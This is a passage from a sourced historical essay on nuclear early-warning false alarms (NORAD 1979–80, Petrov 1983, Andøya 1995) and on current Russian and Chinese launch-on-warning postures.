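Accounts differ on whether nuclear forces also went on alert. The Union of Concerned Scientists describes missile crews on the highest alert and bomber crews boarding their planes, and Kimball (2019), in *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe*, writes that both forces were on full alert. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that no US nuclear force had raised its readiness. Brown's account is probably right. Although he had an interest in sounding reassuring, the memorandum was secret, he admitted that mistakes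 had been made, and the following June he readily reported that bomber crews had started their engines.

### What the "wrong tape" story leaves out

Newspapers soon reported, based on Pentagon briefings, that someone at NORAD had loaded an exercise tape into the live computer by mistake. Many later accounts repeat this story, which resembles OTA's example of an operator error that looks like an attack. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this story a distortion. It says engineers were running the attack simulation to test the 427M computers when it was "inexplicably transferred into the regular warning display".

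A test tape may well have been involved in the November 1979 alarm. The State Department told NATO allies that month that part of one had been transmitted by mistake, though not through an operator's error. But nobody has explained how the test data reached the live display. After four months of investigation, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that the "precise mode of failure" of a device called the Message Generator Recorder could not be replicated. A final test on 14 February had not helped. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had been at fault.

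NORAD was running simulated attacks on equipment from which they could reach the live system, which was a bigger problem than a careless operator would have been. NORAD officials had recognised this danger and recommended a separate computer for testing, but the request was refused for lack of funds. After the alarm, a separate test centre was approved in less than two months instead of the usual 12 to 18, according to Hart and Goldwater. It began work in September 1980.

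In the meantime NORAD relied on new rules. Brown assured Carter that the possibility of a recurrence "has been eliminated", because nobody could now connect the test computer to the main system without coordination and warning. Test data got into the live system twice the following March. According to memoranda in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980), on 5 March a new radar's computer treated a simulated missile as real and reported it to NORAD. The next day, an operator at a satellite ground station in Australia followed a mistaken instruction, put a switch in the wrong position and transmitted simulated data as genuine.

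A general was monitoring each test. Staff recognised both errors immediately, and no forces reacted. For the second test, NORAD had notified everyone 72 hours ahead and set up a telephone link between the participants. The precautions limited the consequences but did not eliminate the error.

### May and June 1980

The next alarms began with a fault in the equipment that carried messages out of NORAD. NORAD constantly tested its lines by sending the other command posts a message in the format of an attack report, with zeroes for the numbers of missiles. A device called a multiplexer assembled these messages. When one of its circuits failed, which investigators blamed on a 46-cent chip, the multiplexer began replacing some of the zeroes with twos at random, so different command posts received different numbers.

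On 28 May the screen at Strategic Air Command showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds. The only response was to start a technical investigation, according to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memorandum from Brown to Carter.

The alarm of 3 June was more serious. At about 2:26 a.m. in Washington, Strategic Air Command's screen showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. The number rose eighteen seconds later and soon reached 200. Officers telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. In less than two minutes, the duty controller nevertheless ordered bomber and tanker crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. When the screen cleared, the crews shut down the engines but stayed aboard.

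Six minutes after the first false report, the screen showed 2,020 missiles, supposedly detected by the northern early-warning radars. After 12 minutes, the Pentagon's display began showing 200 missiles. Shortly afterwards it showed 220 land-based missiles as having already hit their targets, which the officers there had good reason to doubt.

By this time, all four posts were convinced that the data were false. The Pentagon's duty officer convened a threat assessment conference anyway, to close the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no attack. But the conference set off further precautions. Pacific Command's airborne command post prepared to leave, and took off after NORAD's commander had already confirmed that there was no threat. According to the fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) circulated two days later, the president's command aircraft had also taxied into position at Andrews,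 but the Pentagon held it there. The conference ended 32 minutes after the first false report, and the bomber alert ended a minute later.

Hart and Goldwater found three reasons the officers had disbelieved the screens. No sensor had detected a missile, the numbers followed no pattern that an attack would produce, and the command posts were seeing different attacks. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route and never showed the false missiles. This helped NORAD judge the alarm correctly, but it also meant that NORAD could not see what its equipment was sending to everyone else.

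NORAD then put its computers back into the same configuration to try to reproduce the fault, and on the afternoon of 6 June it succeeded. Strategic Air Command's screen showed 2,000 missiles, and bomber crews started their engines again. The software that engineers had installed to catch the error did not work. This alert lasted 17 minutes. The president's command aircraft stayed where it was, according to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980).

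The chip probably caused the false alarm, but this is not certain. In July, Brown told Carter that NORAD had been unable to make the suspected circuit fail again in tests. The message design was arguably a bigger problem, because it allowed a worn-out part to turn a routine line check into a report of nuclear war. NORAD changed the format, added checks for corrupted messages and installed a display of what it was transmitting. Strategic Air Command told its duty officers to compare NORAD's report with the direct sensor data, under most conditions, before alerting the bombers.

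These alarms also show a limit of dual phenomenology. The McDonnell Douglas analysts had considered the chance that two sensors would produce matching false alarms, but in November and June the sensors were working properly. The false attacks arose between the sensors and the screens, where one fault could make hundreds of nonexistent missiles appear. The rule still protected the country because officers could see some of the sensor data directly. Someone who had only the processed display would have had much less evidence for judging whether an attack was real.

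### The date of Brzezinski's telephone call

The best-known story about these alarms comes from Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser. Robert Gates, who worked on the White House staff and later became defence secretary, retold it in a 1996 memoir. William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, woke him at three in the morning to report that 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. In a second call, Odom raised the number to 2,200. Brzezinski did not wake his wife, since he expected everyone to be dead within half an hour. He was a minute away from telephoning Carter when Odom called again to say that other warning systems had detected nothing.

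Gates attributed the alarm to exercise tapes, and the National Security Archive's 2012 account accordingly dated the call to 9 November 1979. UPI (2019) likewise had analysts seeing the November attack at 3 a.m. But most of the evidence fits 3 June 1980 better:

- The June alarm lasted from 2:26 until about 3 a.m. in Washington. A contemporary newspaper report, which survives in part as NTI's *Error Alerts U.S. Forces To a False Missile Attack* (1979), placed the November alarm "yesterday morning". That would be an odd way to describe 3 a.m., though not an impossible one.
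- The number 2,200 consists of twos and zeroes, like the false counts in June. The November screens showed 1,400 missiles. (Gates's figure of 250 fits neither alarm.)
- Documents released in 2020 put Odom on the Pentagon's conference call on 3 June. "I monitored the call last night – eerie," he wrote.
- Brzezinski asked Odom to make sure that Strategic Air Command was launching its planes. Bomber crews had started their engines in June, whereas in November, according to Brown, they had done nothing.
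- In November, officials told reporters that the alarm had not been urgent enough to notify top officials. The Archive's editors suspected in 2012 that these officials were concealing the call to Brzezinski. If the call came in June, there was nothing to conceal.

The main evidence for dating the call to November is the cause that Gates gave. But Gates was retelling someone else's recollection many years later, and could easily have confused the cause of the June alarm with the more famous one. When Kimball revised his essay in March 2020, after the new documents appeared, he moved the call to 3 June but still blamed the attack simulation, which had nothing to do with the June alarm.

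The story may also include details from a third night. At 4 a.m. on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon telephoned Odom about the supposed missile off Oregon. He told Brzezinski that the experience was "chilling" and had made him wonder how to use the four or five minutes left, as the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) recounts. According to Odom's memorandum, *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, the duty officers considered bringing Brzezinski into the call but did not.

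The call to Brzezinski therefore probably came on 3 June 1980, if it happened roughly as Gates described. The details are harder to believe. The June threat assessment conference began only after the command posts had decided that the attack was false, so it is unclear why Odom would have reported 2,200 missiles as an all-out attack. Neither Brown's chronology for Carter nor Brzezinski's fact sheet mentions a call to Brzezinski. Brzezinski's memory is the only source for the claim that he was one minute from waking the president.

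### Brezhnev's protest

The Soviet Union learned of the November alarm from the American press, if not earlier from its intelligence services. On 14 November the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, sent Carter a secret message that called the incident "fraught with a tremendous danger" and said there "should be no errors in such matters". He was particularly worried about reports that nobody had informed the top American leaders.

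Odom suspected propaganda, and when the Soviet news agency TASS published similar comments, he took this as confirmation that Brezhnev had wanted to exploit Carter's known dislike of nuclear weapons. He argued for a sharp reply in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's senior adviser on Soviet affairs, disagreed and called the draft reply "gratuitously snotty". In a note to the secretary of state, published among the papers of the State Department (1979), he asked whether Americans would not worry if a similar Soviet alert put a dozen planes in the air. He added that false alerts were not rare and that there was "a complacency about handling them that disturbs me".

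The United States chose the sharper version of the reply. On 4 December, nearly three weeks after Brezhnev's message, an American official told the Soviet embassy that the message was "inaccurate and unacceptable" and that US forces were under reliable control. The Soviet side answered that it had raised the matter out of "profound and natural concern". Whatever Brezhnev's motives, Shulman had the better argument, because a government that keeps its own missiles ready to fire on warning has good reason to care whether its opponent's warning system works.

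In June 1980 reporters asked whether a false alarm could set off a chain reaction. Soviet duty officers might detect American bombers preparing for war and raise their own alert. American sensors would then pick up genuine Soviet preparations, which would make the false attack on the screens look more plausible. An unnamed defence official would not rule this out, saying, "I hope they have as secure a system as we do."

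There is no evidence that the Soviet Union reacted in this way to any of the four alarms. In June the bombers never left their parking places, which limited what Soviet observers could see, and the alert ended in about half an hour. The danger would be greater in a crisis, when both sides would be watching more closely and would already have moved some forces. Each government could then reasonably see its own precautions as defensive and the other's as strategic warning. The precautions are also hard to give up. Brown told Carter that because the Air Force no longer kept armed bombers constantly in the air, it had to prepare them for take-off at almost any sign of an attack.

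### The dispute over human safeguards

On 7 June 1980, Brown privately told Carter that the computers' repeated failures had further weakened his confidence in them and that he considered the situation "very serious". He also wanted to pursue repairs "with a minimum of publicity". Yet he trusted the people who read the screens. A week later, in suggested answers to questions about the alarms, *False Missile Alerts* (Brown, 1980) stated that automated equipment might occasionally produce misleading indications, but that "human safeguards" would catch them and there was "no chance that any irretrievable actions would be taken based on ambiguous computer information".

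Hart and Goldwater mostly agreed. They wrote that the June alarms had "in no way" brought the United States close to nuclear war, because trained people had evaluated the data correctly. But once the officers had decided that the data were false, there had been "an air of confusion" while they looked for the source, and the senators wondered whether the same people could have dealt with a real attack if stray data had come first. Brown also worried that repeated false alarms might lead someone to ignore a real one. Launching on warning can fail either because officers act on a false alarm or because they dismiss a real one, and training them to be more sceptical makes the first error less likely but the second more likely.

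Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist, was more critical in his 1993 book *The Limits of Safety*. He treated the alarms as "normal accidents", failures that complex systems will eventually produce however careful their operators are. He also thought the officers had been lucky, and that they might have launched bombers or gone further if a false attack had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a serious political confrontation. He thought the real problem was the design of the command system, and that defence officials avoided learning this by blaming a cheap chip or a person with a tape.

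The record supports much of this. The Soviet training launch that set off a threat assessment conference came within ten days of the two March tests that leaked into the live system, so the kind of coincidence Sagan feared was plausible. Officials were also wary of outside scrutiny. When a White House adviser proposed a study of accidental nuclear war in July 1980, Odom (1980), in *Meeting with Eizenstat on WH Study of Accidental Nuclear War*, objected that it could lead to debates about weaknesses in the command system, "debates we cannot win".

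NORAD did learn some things from the false alarms. It launched no fighters in June 1980, and it built its test centre and redesigned its messages. But its repairs tended to address the last failure, and the next one had a different cause. Brown warned Carter that an unrelated malfunction might cause another false alert. Sagan's position was similar, but he and Brown disagreed about whether people would always catch the error.

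Four threat assessment conferences are too few to settle that question. If each had carried a one-in-ten chance of disaster, all four would still have ended safely about two times in three. Better evidence for Brown is that officers doubted the false attacks within a minute in November and within two or three minutes in June. This is strong evidence that officers can catch a fault when the sensors detect nothing and the command posts' displays disagree, but we can infer little from it about a fault that shows a consistent attack on all the screens during a crisis.

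Bruce Blair criticized a later step. He argued that once launch under attack became part of the war plan, older safeguards weakened, especially the requirement to confirm that a Soviet attack was in progress or had already landed. The alarms did not test this claim, because none reached the president. Officers could undo everything they did. Fighters landed and bomber crews switched off their engines. A president who launched missiles could not have recalled them, and on Blair's schedule would have had to decide in about the time that NORAD took to dismiss the November attack. Brown may have been right about his duty officers, but his "no chance" also covered presidents, about whom he had no evidence either way.

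Odom disliked public studies but reached a conclusion similar to Blair's. In *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*, a memorandum to Brzezinski written just after the June alarms, he urged investment in a command system that could survive a very large attack. The president could then choose when to respond, instead of having to decide in the few minutes a NORAD warning allowed. Odom attached his earlier argument against an option whose name is still classified, presumably launch under attack.

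Carter signed a directive on keeping the government running during a nuclear war on 30 June and another on nuclear targeting on 25 July, and the launch option stayed in the war plan. According to the Office of the Historian's *Preface* to the published documents, both directives were being prepared before the June alarms, which intensified existing concern about the command system.

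## The 1983 Soviet satellite alarm and the 1995 Norwegian rocket

Officers caught the American false alarms of November 1979 and June 1980 by checking them against working sensors. The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 was harder to check because the error began with what a satellite detected. The Soviet Union's new warning satellites indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the satellite command centre, judged the alarm false and later became famous as the man who saved the world. Whether he did depends mostly on what Soviet leaders would have done if he had told them the attack was real, which specialists still dispute.

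### How Oko looked for missiles

The satellites belonged to a system called Oko, an old Russian word for "eye". Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, used the satellites' orbits, the physics of infrared light and published American data to work out how the system operated. Each satellite took 12 hours to complete a long, narrow orbit at altitudes between about 1,200 and 32,000 kilometres. Once a day it reached its highest point over northern Europe. From there the American missile fields lay close to the visible edge of the Earth, so a missile that had climbed out of the lower atmosphere would appear against black space.

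Soviet designers chose this shallow view to limit interference from reflected sunlight. A satellite looking straight down sees sunlight reflected from clouds and the ground, which can hide a missile's exhaust or be mistaken for it. At the edge of the Earth, reflected sunlight passes through much more air before it reaches the satellite. Water vapour and carbon dioxide in that air absorb infrared light at the wavelengths where hot exhaust, which consists largely of the same two gases, shines most brightly. Forden and colleagues think the detectors had filters that let through only one narrow band, at about 2.7 or 4.3 micrometres. The air also hid the missile until it had climbed at least 10 kilometres, and possibly 30 or 40, so the designers gave up seeing the first minute or so of its flight in return for fewer false alarms.

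The Oko satellites sent nearly all their raw data to the ground, where computers analysed it to determine whether a signal came from a missile. The designers were particularly proud of automating this step, although operators could also view the sensor images. The Soviet Union formally accepted Oko for service in December 1982, before it was fully ready, according to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018).

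On the night of the alarm, the satellite Cosmos 1382 was watching the United States from near the top of its orbit. From the satellite's position, the sun was directly behind the missile fields around Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana. Forden and colleagues suggest that scattered high clouds were over Malmstrom. Clouds usually scatter sunlight in every direction, but near the equinox the sun, clouds and satellite could line up so that the clouds acted like mirrors. Because the clouds were high, their reflections would also have avoided much of the air meant to absorb them. Designers had chosen the satellite's viewing angle to suppress reflected sunlight, but under these conditions it would have made the reflections far brighter.

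This explanation is an informed guess, but it fits the finding of the Soviet inquiry, which reportedly blamed software that misread the signal in difficult lighting. It also explains why the computer counted one launch, then another, and eventually five, as different clouds reflected sunlight. These false missiles were more convincing than the random twos on the American screens in 1980 because they seemed to come from a real missile field and appeared one after another.

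The following year the Soviet Union apparently began using a satellite in geostationary orbit over the eastern Atlantic as a backup. This dealt with the particular error that had caused the alarm, because the sun could not line up with both satellites at once. It did not provide dual phenomenology, since both satellites detected infrared light.

### Petrov's decision

Petrov was a software engineer as well as an officer, and few people could have known Oko's weaknesses better than he did. As deputy head of the department of combat algorithms, he spent most of his time adjusting Oko's software, and he regularly worked 12-hour shifts at the command centre to keep up with the system.

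The alarm sounded shortly after midnight. Petrov told the BBC, in an interview quoted by RFE/RL, that his screen "turned bright red". It displayed the word "launch", and he recalled in later interviews that the computer had rated the warning at its highest level of reliability. Within minutes the computer had counted enough launches to report a missile attack. Petrov's crew checked the equipment and software and found nothing wrong.

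The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Soviet False Alarm Incident and Able Archer 83* (2022) describes the word on the screen as an automatic order to prepare for retaliation. This is probably a mistake. Podvig's *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025), the fullest recent account of the incident, explains that only the national leadership could authorise the step that made a launch possible, so the word more likely described what the computer had registered.

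Petrov gave several reasons for doubting the computer. He expected an American attack to involve far more than five missiles, and he thought an attack without warning was unlikely, even though relations were bad. He knew that Oko was new and that false alarms happened. His crew also could not see the launches in the picture from the sensors. Only this last reason gave him information about that night. The others were sensible, but they concerned what an attack or a fault would usually look like. An attacker might well begin with a few missiles aimed at radars or command posts, although it would probably fire them from submarines rather than from Montana.

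Smithsonian Magazine's *Man Who Saved the World From Nuclear Annihilation Dies at 77* adds that ground radars showed no missiles. This could not have told Petrov much at first, because the radars would have shown none for roughly the first 15 minutes of a real attack. Radars cannot see over the horizon, and Soviet radars gave at most about 15 minutes' warning of missiles that took about 30 minutes to arrive.

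Petrov reported to the command centre of the early-warning army, the next level up, that he considered the alarm false. The computer had already sent the alarm on, although popular versions of the story say he held it back. According to Podvig, it appears to have passed automatically through the early-warning army and the Air Defence Forces to the General Staff, and Petrov's assessment followed by the same route. He therefore could not have stopped the warning from reaching Moscow, but he could tell the people who received it that the officer closest to the satellites did not believe it.

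### What is documented and what Petrov remembered

Podvig calls documents about Soviet nuclear accidents "virtually nonexistent", and most of what is known comes from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. The National Security Archive (2018) acknowledges that historians have the same difficulty with the wider tension of that autumn.

There is still good evidence of a serious false alarm. Yuri Votintsev, a retired general who had commanded the Soviet missile-warning and missile-defence forces, wrote about it in a Russian military history journal in 1993. His account is the source for the high-level inquiry that reported to the defence minister and for its finding about the lighting. The Washington Post published its account of Petrov's night only in 1999 (Sweeney 2022, *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound*). A semi-official Russian history also mentions the alarm and records a "stern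 conversation" between the minister and the system's chief designer. It dates the alarm to July 1983, which may simply be an error.

Most of what we know about Petrov's reasoning comes from his own accounts, including a January 2006 interview with the American journalist David Hoffman. He also said he believed the investigators wanted to blame him for faults in a system that had been rushed into service. There is no particular reason to doubt him, but he was explaining, more than twenty years later, a decision he had made in a few minutes. The log that might have confirmed the details was incomplete, and his superiors reprimanded him for not filling it in.

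Chatham House's *Uncertainty and complexity in nuclear decision-making* (2022) uses the 1983 alarm as a case study in how people decide under pressure, and emphasises Petrov's trust in his "gut feeling". This somewhat understates the basis for his judgment, since he had helped to maintain the software and had looked at the picture before he reported.

### Whether a confirmed warning would have led to a launch

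Podvig thinks that even if Petrov had reported the alarm as a real attack, a launch would have been extremely unlikely, because the Soviet Union did not plan to launch on warning. In the late 1960s, rival missile designers argued about which missiles to build and how to use them, a dispute that became known as the "small civil war". A government commission considered launching on warning but rejected it, and recommended that the Soviet Union ride out an attack and retaliate with missiles in hardened silos.

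The commission's choice made sense at the time because American missiles of the 1970s were not accurate enough to destroy most of the silos, and the Soviet Union did not need many missiles to survive. In one Soviet document, planners assumed that only about 15 per cent of mobile launchers would survive an attack, but that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. If planners considered that enough, they had little reason to fire early.

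Geography also made launching on warning difficult for the Soviet Union. The United States had radars in Greenland and Britain, far in front of its territory, while Soviet radars stood mostly around the edge of the country. Satellites could in principle double the warning time to about 30 minutes. But Soviet leaders who also wanted radar confirmation would still have had 15 minutes at most, and much less if the missiles came from submarines. To use the extra time, they would have had to rely solely on the satellites, which had reported sunlight as missile launches in September 1983.

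The procedure that Podvig describes had a delay built into it:

1. The warning system raises an alarm. The duty officer at the General Staff connects the top political leader, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff.
2. If they agree, they send a "preliminary command". In peacetime the missile forces are physically unable to carry out a launch order, and this command makes them able to.
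3. The General Staff waits for confirmation of the attack, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
4. The leaders order a launch or decide against one. They might not have retaliated for a single explosion, which they could have taken for an accident.

In this system, a false alarm could at worst have produced the preliminary command. Chatham House is more worried about the incident but also names the preliminary command as the possible next step. That command would still have removed a physical barrier to launching, and if American intelligence had noticed the change, it could have looked like preparation for a first strike.

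A country that waits for explosions before launching risks losing its leaders to the first ones. The Soviet Union addressed this risk with Perimeter, a system whose command missiles would fly over the country and transmit launch orders directly to the silos, bypassing damaged command posts. A preliminary command would also give a reserve command post conditional authority to launch. Its staff would first have to confirm that nuclear explosions had taken place and that they had lost contact with both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post. Perimeter is often called the "Dead Hand", after the idea that it could launch automatically once these conditions were met. Soviet officials discussed such a mode in the 1980s, including a plan to warn the adversary whenever they switched it on, but it did not get enough support from the leadership. According to Podvig, the system never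 operated that way. Perimeter therefore allowed retaliation after a decapitation strike without requiring anyone to launch on sensor data alone.

### The evidence for Podvig and for Blair

Bruce Blair believed that launch on warning became central to Soviet strategy, and some of the evidence for this is hard to dismiss. American intelligence thought much of the Soviet land-based missile force might be able to launch in about three minutes, and a country that planned to absorb an attack first would not obviously need to launch that quickly. Soviet officials had also raised the possibility of launch on warning at the 1970 arms talks.

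However, the Soviet Union had another use for missiles that could launch quickly. In the early 1980s it began preparing to launch from under attack, which in Soviet usage meant firing after the first warheads had landed but while others were still on their way. The missiles also had to be able to take off after nuclear explosions at neighbouring silos, so engineers hardened everything from the electronics to the missile bodies. Gennady Khromov, who worked on these programmes for the government's Military Industrial Commission, compared the cost to that of building the hardened silos a decade earlier. The Soviet Union would have had much less reason to pay for this if it had expected its missiles to leave before any warheads arrived.

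Some of the disagreement may come from translation. The Russian term for launching from under attack, *otvetno-vstrechny udar*, often appears in English as "launch on warning". Khromov insisted that this translation was wrong and that leaders could give the order only after the first nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff, by contrast, used "launch under attack" for a launch before the first impact. An American analyst could easily have concluded from Soviet statements that a plan included launch on warning when it did not.

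The dates still fit poorly with Podvig's account, because the intelligence reports are from the late 1970s, before most of the work on launching from under attack. He does say that early warning started to matter more in the late 1970s, and missiles built for quick launch could have served several plans. But the three-minute figure only measures how fast crews could carry out an order, so it doesn't show what their leaders would have waited for before giving it.

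Earlier Soviet false alarms provide some support for Podvig. On 13 January 1978, the commander of a radar unit in the Far East ran the combat computer in training mode while showing the system to a visiting party official, and did not tell higher command. The radar site reported a missile attack from China, and the alarm reached the General Staff. The early-warning army cancelled it about seven minutes before the reported missiles were due to land. In March 1979, another radar computer treated data on an American missile, used for calibration, as a real attack. No one started the procedure for retaliation in either case. By Blair's own timetable for the United States, a president would have to order a launch at least ten minutes before impact, so a country relying on warning would have had to decide before the January 1978 alarm was cancelled. However, the officers may simply not have believed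 the alarm.

Soviet officers seem to have been sceptical of their equipment in general. In the mid-1970s, a technical fault sent an order to go on combat alert to about thirty command centres of the missile forces, and only one obeyed. Such scepticism makes a response to a false alarm less likely, but it could also lead officers to ignore a genuine order, which would weaken deterrence.

The Carnegie Endowment's *How to Avert a Nuclear War* (2015) notes that neither the Soviet Union nor Russia ever explicitly adopted a strategy of retaliating only after an attack, which also supports Blair's side. In *Stabilizing Decisions* (2015), Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired Russian general who worked on nuclear planning, urged the Russian and American presidents to jointly give up launch on warning and stop practising it. It would be odd for him to ask Russia to abandon an option it did not have. But he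 was writing more than thirty years after Petrov's alarm, and Russian plans could have changed.

Podvig is probably right about the Soviet procedure in 1983. His account draws on people who helped build the system, and it explains why the Soviet Union spent so much on surviving the first explosions. He concedes that the system made a true launch on warning technically possible, so the procedure limited the danger but did not eliminate it. In 2000, he and his co-authors called the incident "all but disastrous". His later, calmer view relies on the steps that came after the satellite alarm, which the earlier article barely covered.

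The alarm could have been more dangerous had it come a few weeks later, in November 1983, when NATO rehearsed the use of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. Just after the exercise, the Soviet defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, warned that such exercises were becoming "increasingly difficult to distinguish from a real deployment", in a passage published by the National Security Archive. Petrov had dismissed the alarm partly because he did not expect an attack. During the exercise, an officer on duty and the General Staff might have found an alarm harder to dismiss.

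### The rocket from Andøya

On the morning of 25 January 1995, NASA and Norwegian scientists launched a research rocket from Andøya, an island off north-western Norway, to study the northern lights. The rocket, a four-stage Black Brant XII, was much larger than any scientists had launched there before. It flew north and climbed to about 1,500 kilometres. A Russian radar near Olenegorsk, on the Kola Peninsula, detected it, and by all indications the warning system raised an alarm.

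Forden and colleagues compared the rocket's flight with that of a Trident, the missile carried by American submarines, and found several unlucky resemblances. The rocket's first two stages fell away before it rose into the radar's view. Its third stage also burned out below the radar's horizon, then coasted into view behind the rest of the rocket, much as a Trident's discarded first stage would. The fourth stage flew at about the speed and height of a Trident burning its second stage. The nosecone then came off at roughly the point where a Trident's would.

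The rocket crossed the path that American land-based missiles would take to Moscow. Although it was alone and flying away from Russia, Russian officers could have suspected that it was a Trident missile whose warheads would explode high above the atmosphere and blind the radars, hiding a larger attack behind it. Unlike the missiles reported in 1983, the rocket was real, and the hard part was working out what it was for.

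Nobody outside the Russian government knows for certain how far the alert went. That day, the Russian news agency Interfax reported that missile defences had intercepted the rocket, then withdrew the story about an hour later. Russia had no missile defences in the region. The next day President Boris Yeltsin announced that he had used his Cheget, the terminal often called the nuclear briefcase, to talk to military leaders during the incident. Forden and colleagues accepted in 2000 that Yeltsin had been directly involved in assessing the alarm.

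Podvig later came to doubt the story. No well-informed source without a stake in the story has confirmed that anyone activated the terminals that day. Some evidence suggests that officers demonstrated the Cheget to Yeltsin the next day, and he may have described that demonstration as a crisis. Even if the story is true, the standard procedure would have allowed the leaders to send only the preliminary command, and no account suggests that they did.

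Some Western analysts saw the incident as a possible failure of Russian command and control, while Russian experts replied that it showed the system working. Forden and colleagues found some support for both views. Russia's warning satellites were monitoring the American missile fields and detected no launches, so the rocket was unlikely to be the start of a large attack. But Russia could not reliably detect Trident missiles fired from large parts of the Atlantic and Pacific. A Trident attack from the Atlantic could have destroyed Moscow within ten minutes of radar first detecting it, and one from the Pacific could have arrived without warning.

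Russian leaders reportedly followed the rocket for about ten minutes before ending the alert. That is as long as they would have had to respond to missiles launched from the Atlantic, so they either felt confident that there was no attack or were prepared to let the first warheads land. Neither explanation suggests that Russia was close to firing. Relations with Washington were also unusually good at the time. Chatham House studied the incident partly to see how much the level of tension affects such misperceptions, but one incident during a calm period cannot show how Russian leaders would have interpreted the same radar track in a crisis.

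Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice apparently never reached the radar operators, which was probably the immediate cause of the alarm. Norway later changed its notification procedure. This was an easy fix for one kind of false alarm, but it would help only with launches that a government is willing to announce.

### Russia's current doctrine

Podvig is less sure about Russia today than about the Soviet Union. In 2018, Putin described a response to nuclear attack that sounded like launch on warning, and the published doctrine now allows for it. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, list the conditions under which Russia might use nuclear weapons, according to the version Putin approved in November 2024:

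- Russia receives reliable data that ballistic missiles have been launched against its territory or its allies.
- An enemy uses nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction against Russia, its allies, or Russian forces and facilities abroad.
- An enemy acts against critical state or military sites whose loss would disrupt a nuclear response.
- An enemy attacks Russia or Belarus with conventional weapons and creates a critical threat to their sovereignty or territorial integrity.
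- Russia receives reliable data that aircraft, cruise missiles, drones or similar weapons have been launched on a massive scale and are crossing its border.

The condition about ballistic missiles was already in the 2020 doctrine, and the 2024 version added the one about a massive air attack. Neither requires the incoming weapons to be nuclear, and a radar operator could not tell whether they were. Ifri (2025), a French research institute, sees the new doctrine as part of an effort to restore the credibility of Russian threats after Western countries supported Ukraine despite them. A government with that aim has good reason to publish an alarming list of conditions whether or not it has changed its launch procedures.

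Podvig accordingly treats the doctrine as evidence that Russia might launch on warning, but not that it prefers to. He expects that the basic command procedure is unchanged, because the geography that shaped it has not changed. Kristensen and colleagues also say it is unclear whether the military has changed its plans. They report that missiles in silos and on submarines remain ready to launch within minutes, and that an order from Putin needs the signature of either the defence minister or the chief of the General Staff. An American president can order a launch without anyone else's agreement. About half of Russia's roughly 1,800 deployed strategic warheads are on land-based missiles, so Russia has more to lose by waiting than the United States does, although some of those missiles are mobile.

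### Warning satellites, radars and the war in Ukraine

The doctrine refers to "reliable data", which Russia may have trouble obtaining from space. Its current warning satellites, called Tundra, can apparently detect a missile against the background of the Earth, so they do not need Oko's shallow viewing angle. The full system is supposed to have ten satellites. Four were operating in January 2024 and probably three in March 2025. At the end of 2025, only one may still have been working, since orbital data showed that the others had stopped making their usual corrections.

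That count may have been too pessimistic. Other satellite trackers pointed out in early 2026 that the four newest Tundras had stayed roughly in place and had all begun drifting west together around September 2025, as they might in a planned move. Their radio signals also looked normal. The number of working satellites could therefore be from one to four, and even three would not cover the likely launch areas very reliably.

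Russia has managed without warning satellites before, for a time after the last of the older generation failed around 2015. It depends on radars more than the United States does, and it has invested heavily in its ground network since Forden and colleagues described large gaps there in 2000. But satellites helped to calm the alarm in 1995 by showing that no missiles were leaving American silos. If a radar detected another ambiguous rocket today, Russian officers might have no second sensor with which to rule out a larger attack.

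The war has damaged other parts of Russia's nuclear forces and warning network. In May 2024, a Ukrainian drone attack damaged a missile-warning radar at Armavir, in southern Russia. On 1 June 2025, Ukraine attacked five air bases with drones and, according to Kristensen and colleagues, destroyed seven Tu-95 strategic bombers and four shorter-range Tu-22M3s. Russia has since moved most of its Tu-95s to Ukrainka, a base in the Far East. These attacks arguably met the condition about sites needed for a nuclear response, but Russia did not use nuclear weapons. Its leaders evidently either do not treat the list as a set of automatic triggers or did not think the damage seriously threatened their ability to retaliate.

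In November 2026, Ukrainian drones hit three more radars in the Leningrad region (Militarnyi, *Ukrainian Drones Struck Three Radar Stations That Provided Air Defense*, 2026). These radars protected the port of Ust-Luga against aircraft and had no role in warning of a missile attack. But Russia would presumably rely partly on radars of this kind to judge whether a massive air attack was crossing its border. Each radar it loses makes that harder to judge, in a war where drones constantly cross the border.

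## China's move towards launching on warning

China is adding a prompt-launch option while its forces look vulnerable, much as the United States did in the 1970s. Since 2020 it has built about 320 missile silos in three desert fields, and it has acquired satellites and radars that could warn of an attack on them. The Chinese government has never said it plans to launch on warning. It now seems to have most of the equipment it would need and may be working towards the posture, but probably has not adopted it yet.

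### The older posture

For decades China planned to ride out a nuclear attack and retaliate with whatever survived. Its first leaders thought a few weapons would be enough. Mao Zedong told the Soviet ambassador in 1958 that four hydrogen bombs could completely destroy a country like West Germany. Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, draws on Chinese-language sources to argue that Chinese leaders have always sized the force against whichever country they considered their main enemy. In the 1980s that was the Soviet Union, and once China could strike back at Soviet cities, it stopped building weapons and producing fissile material. China could do very little damage to the United States, which was then almost an ally. In 2019 China still had only about 290 warheads, and its missiles could carry fewer than half of them to the American mainland.

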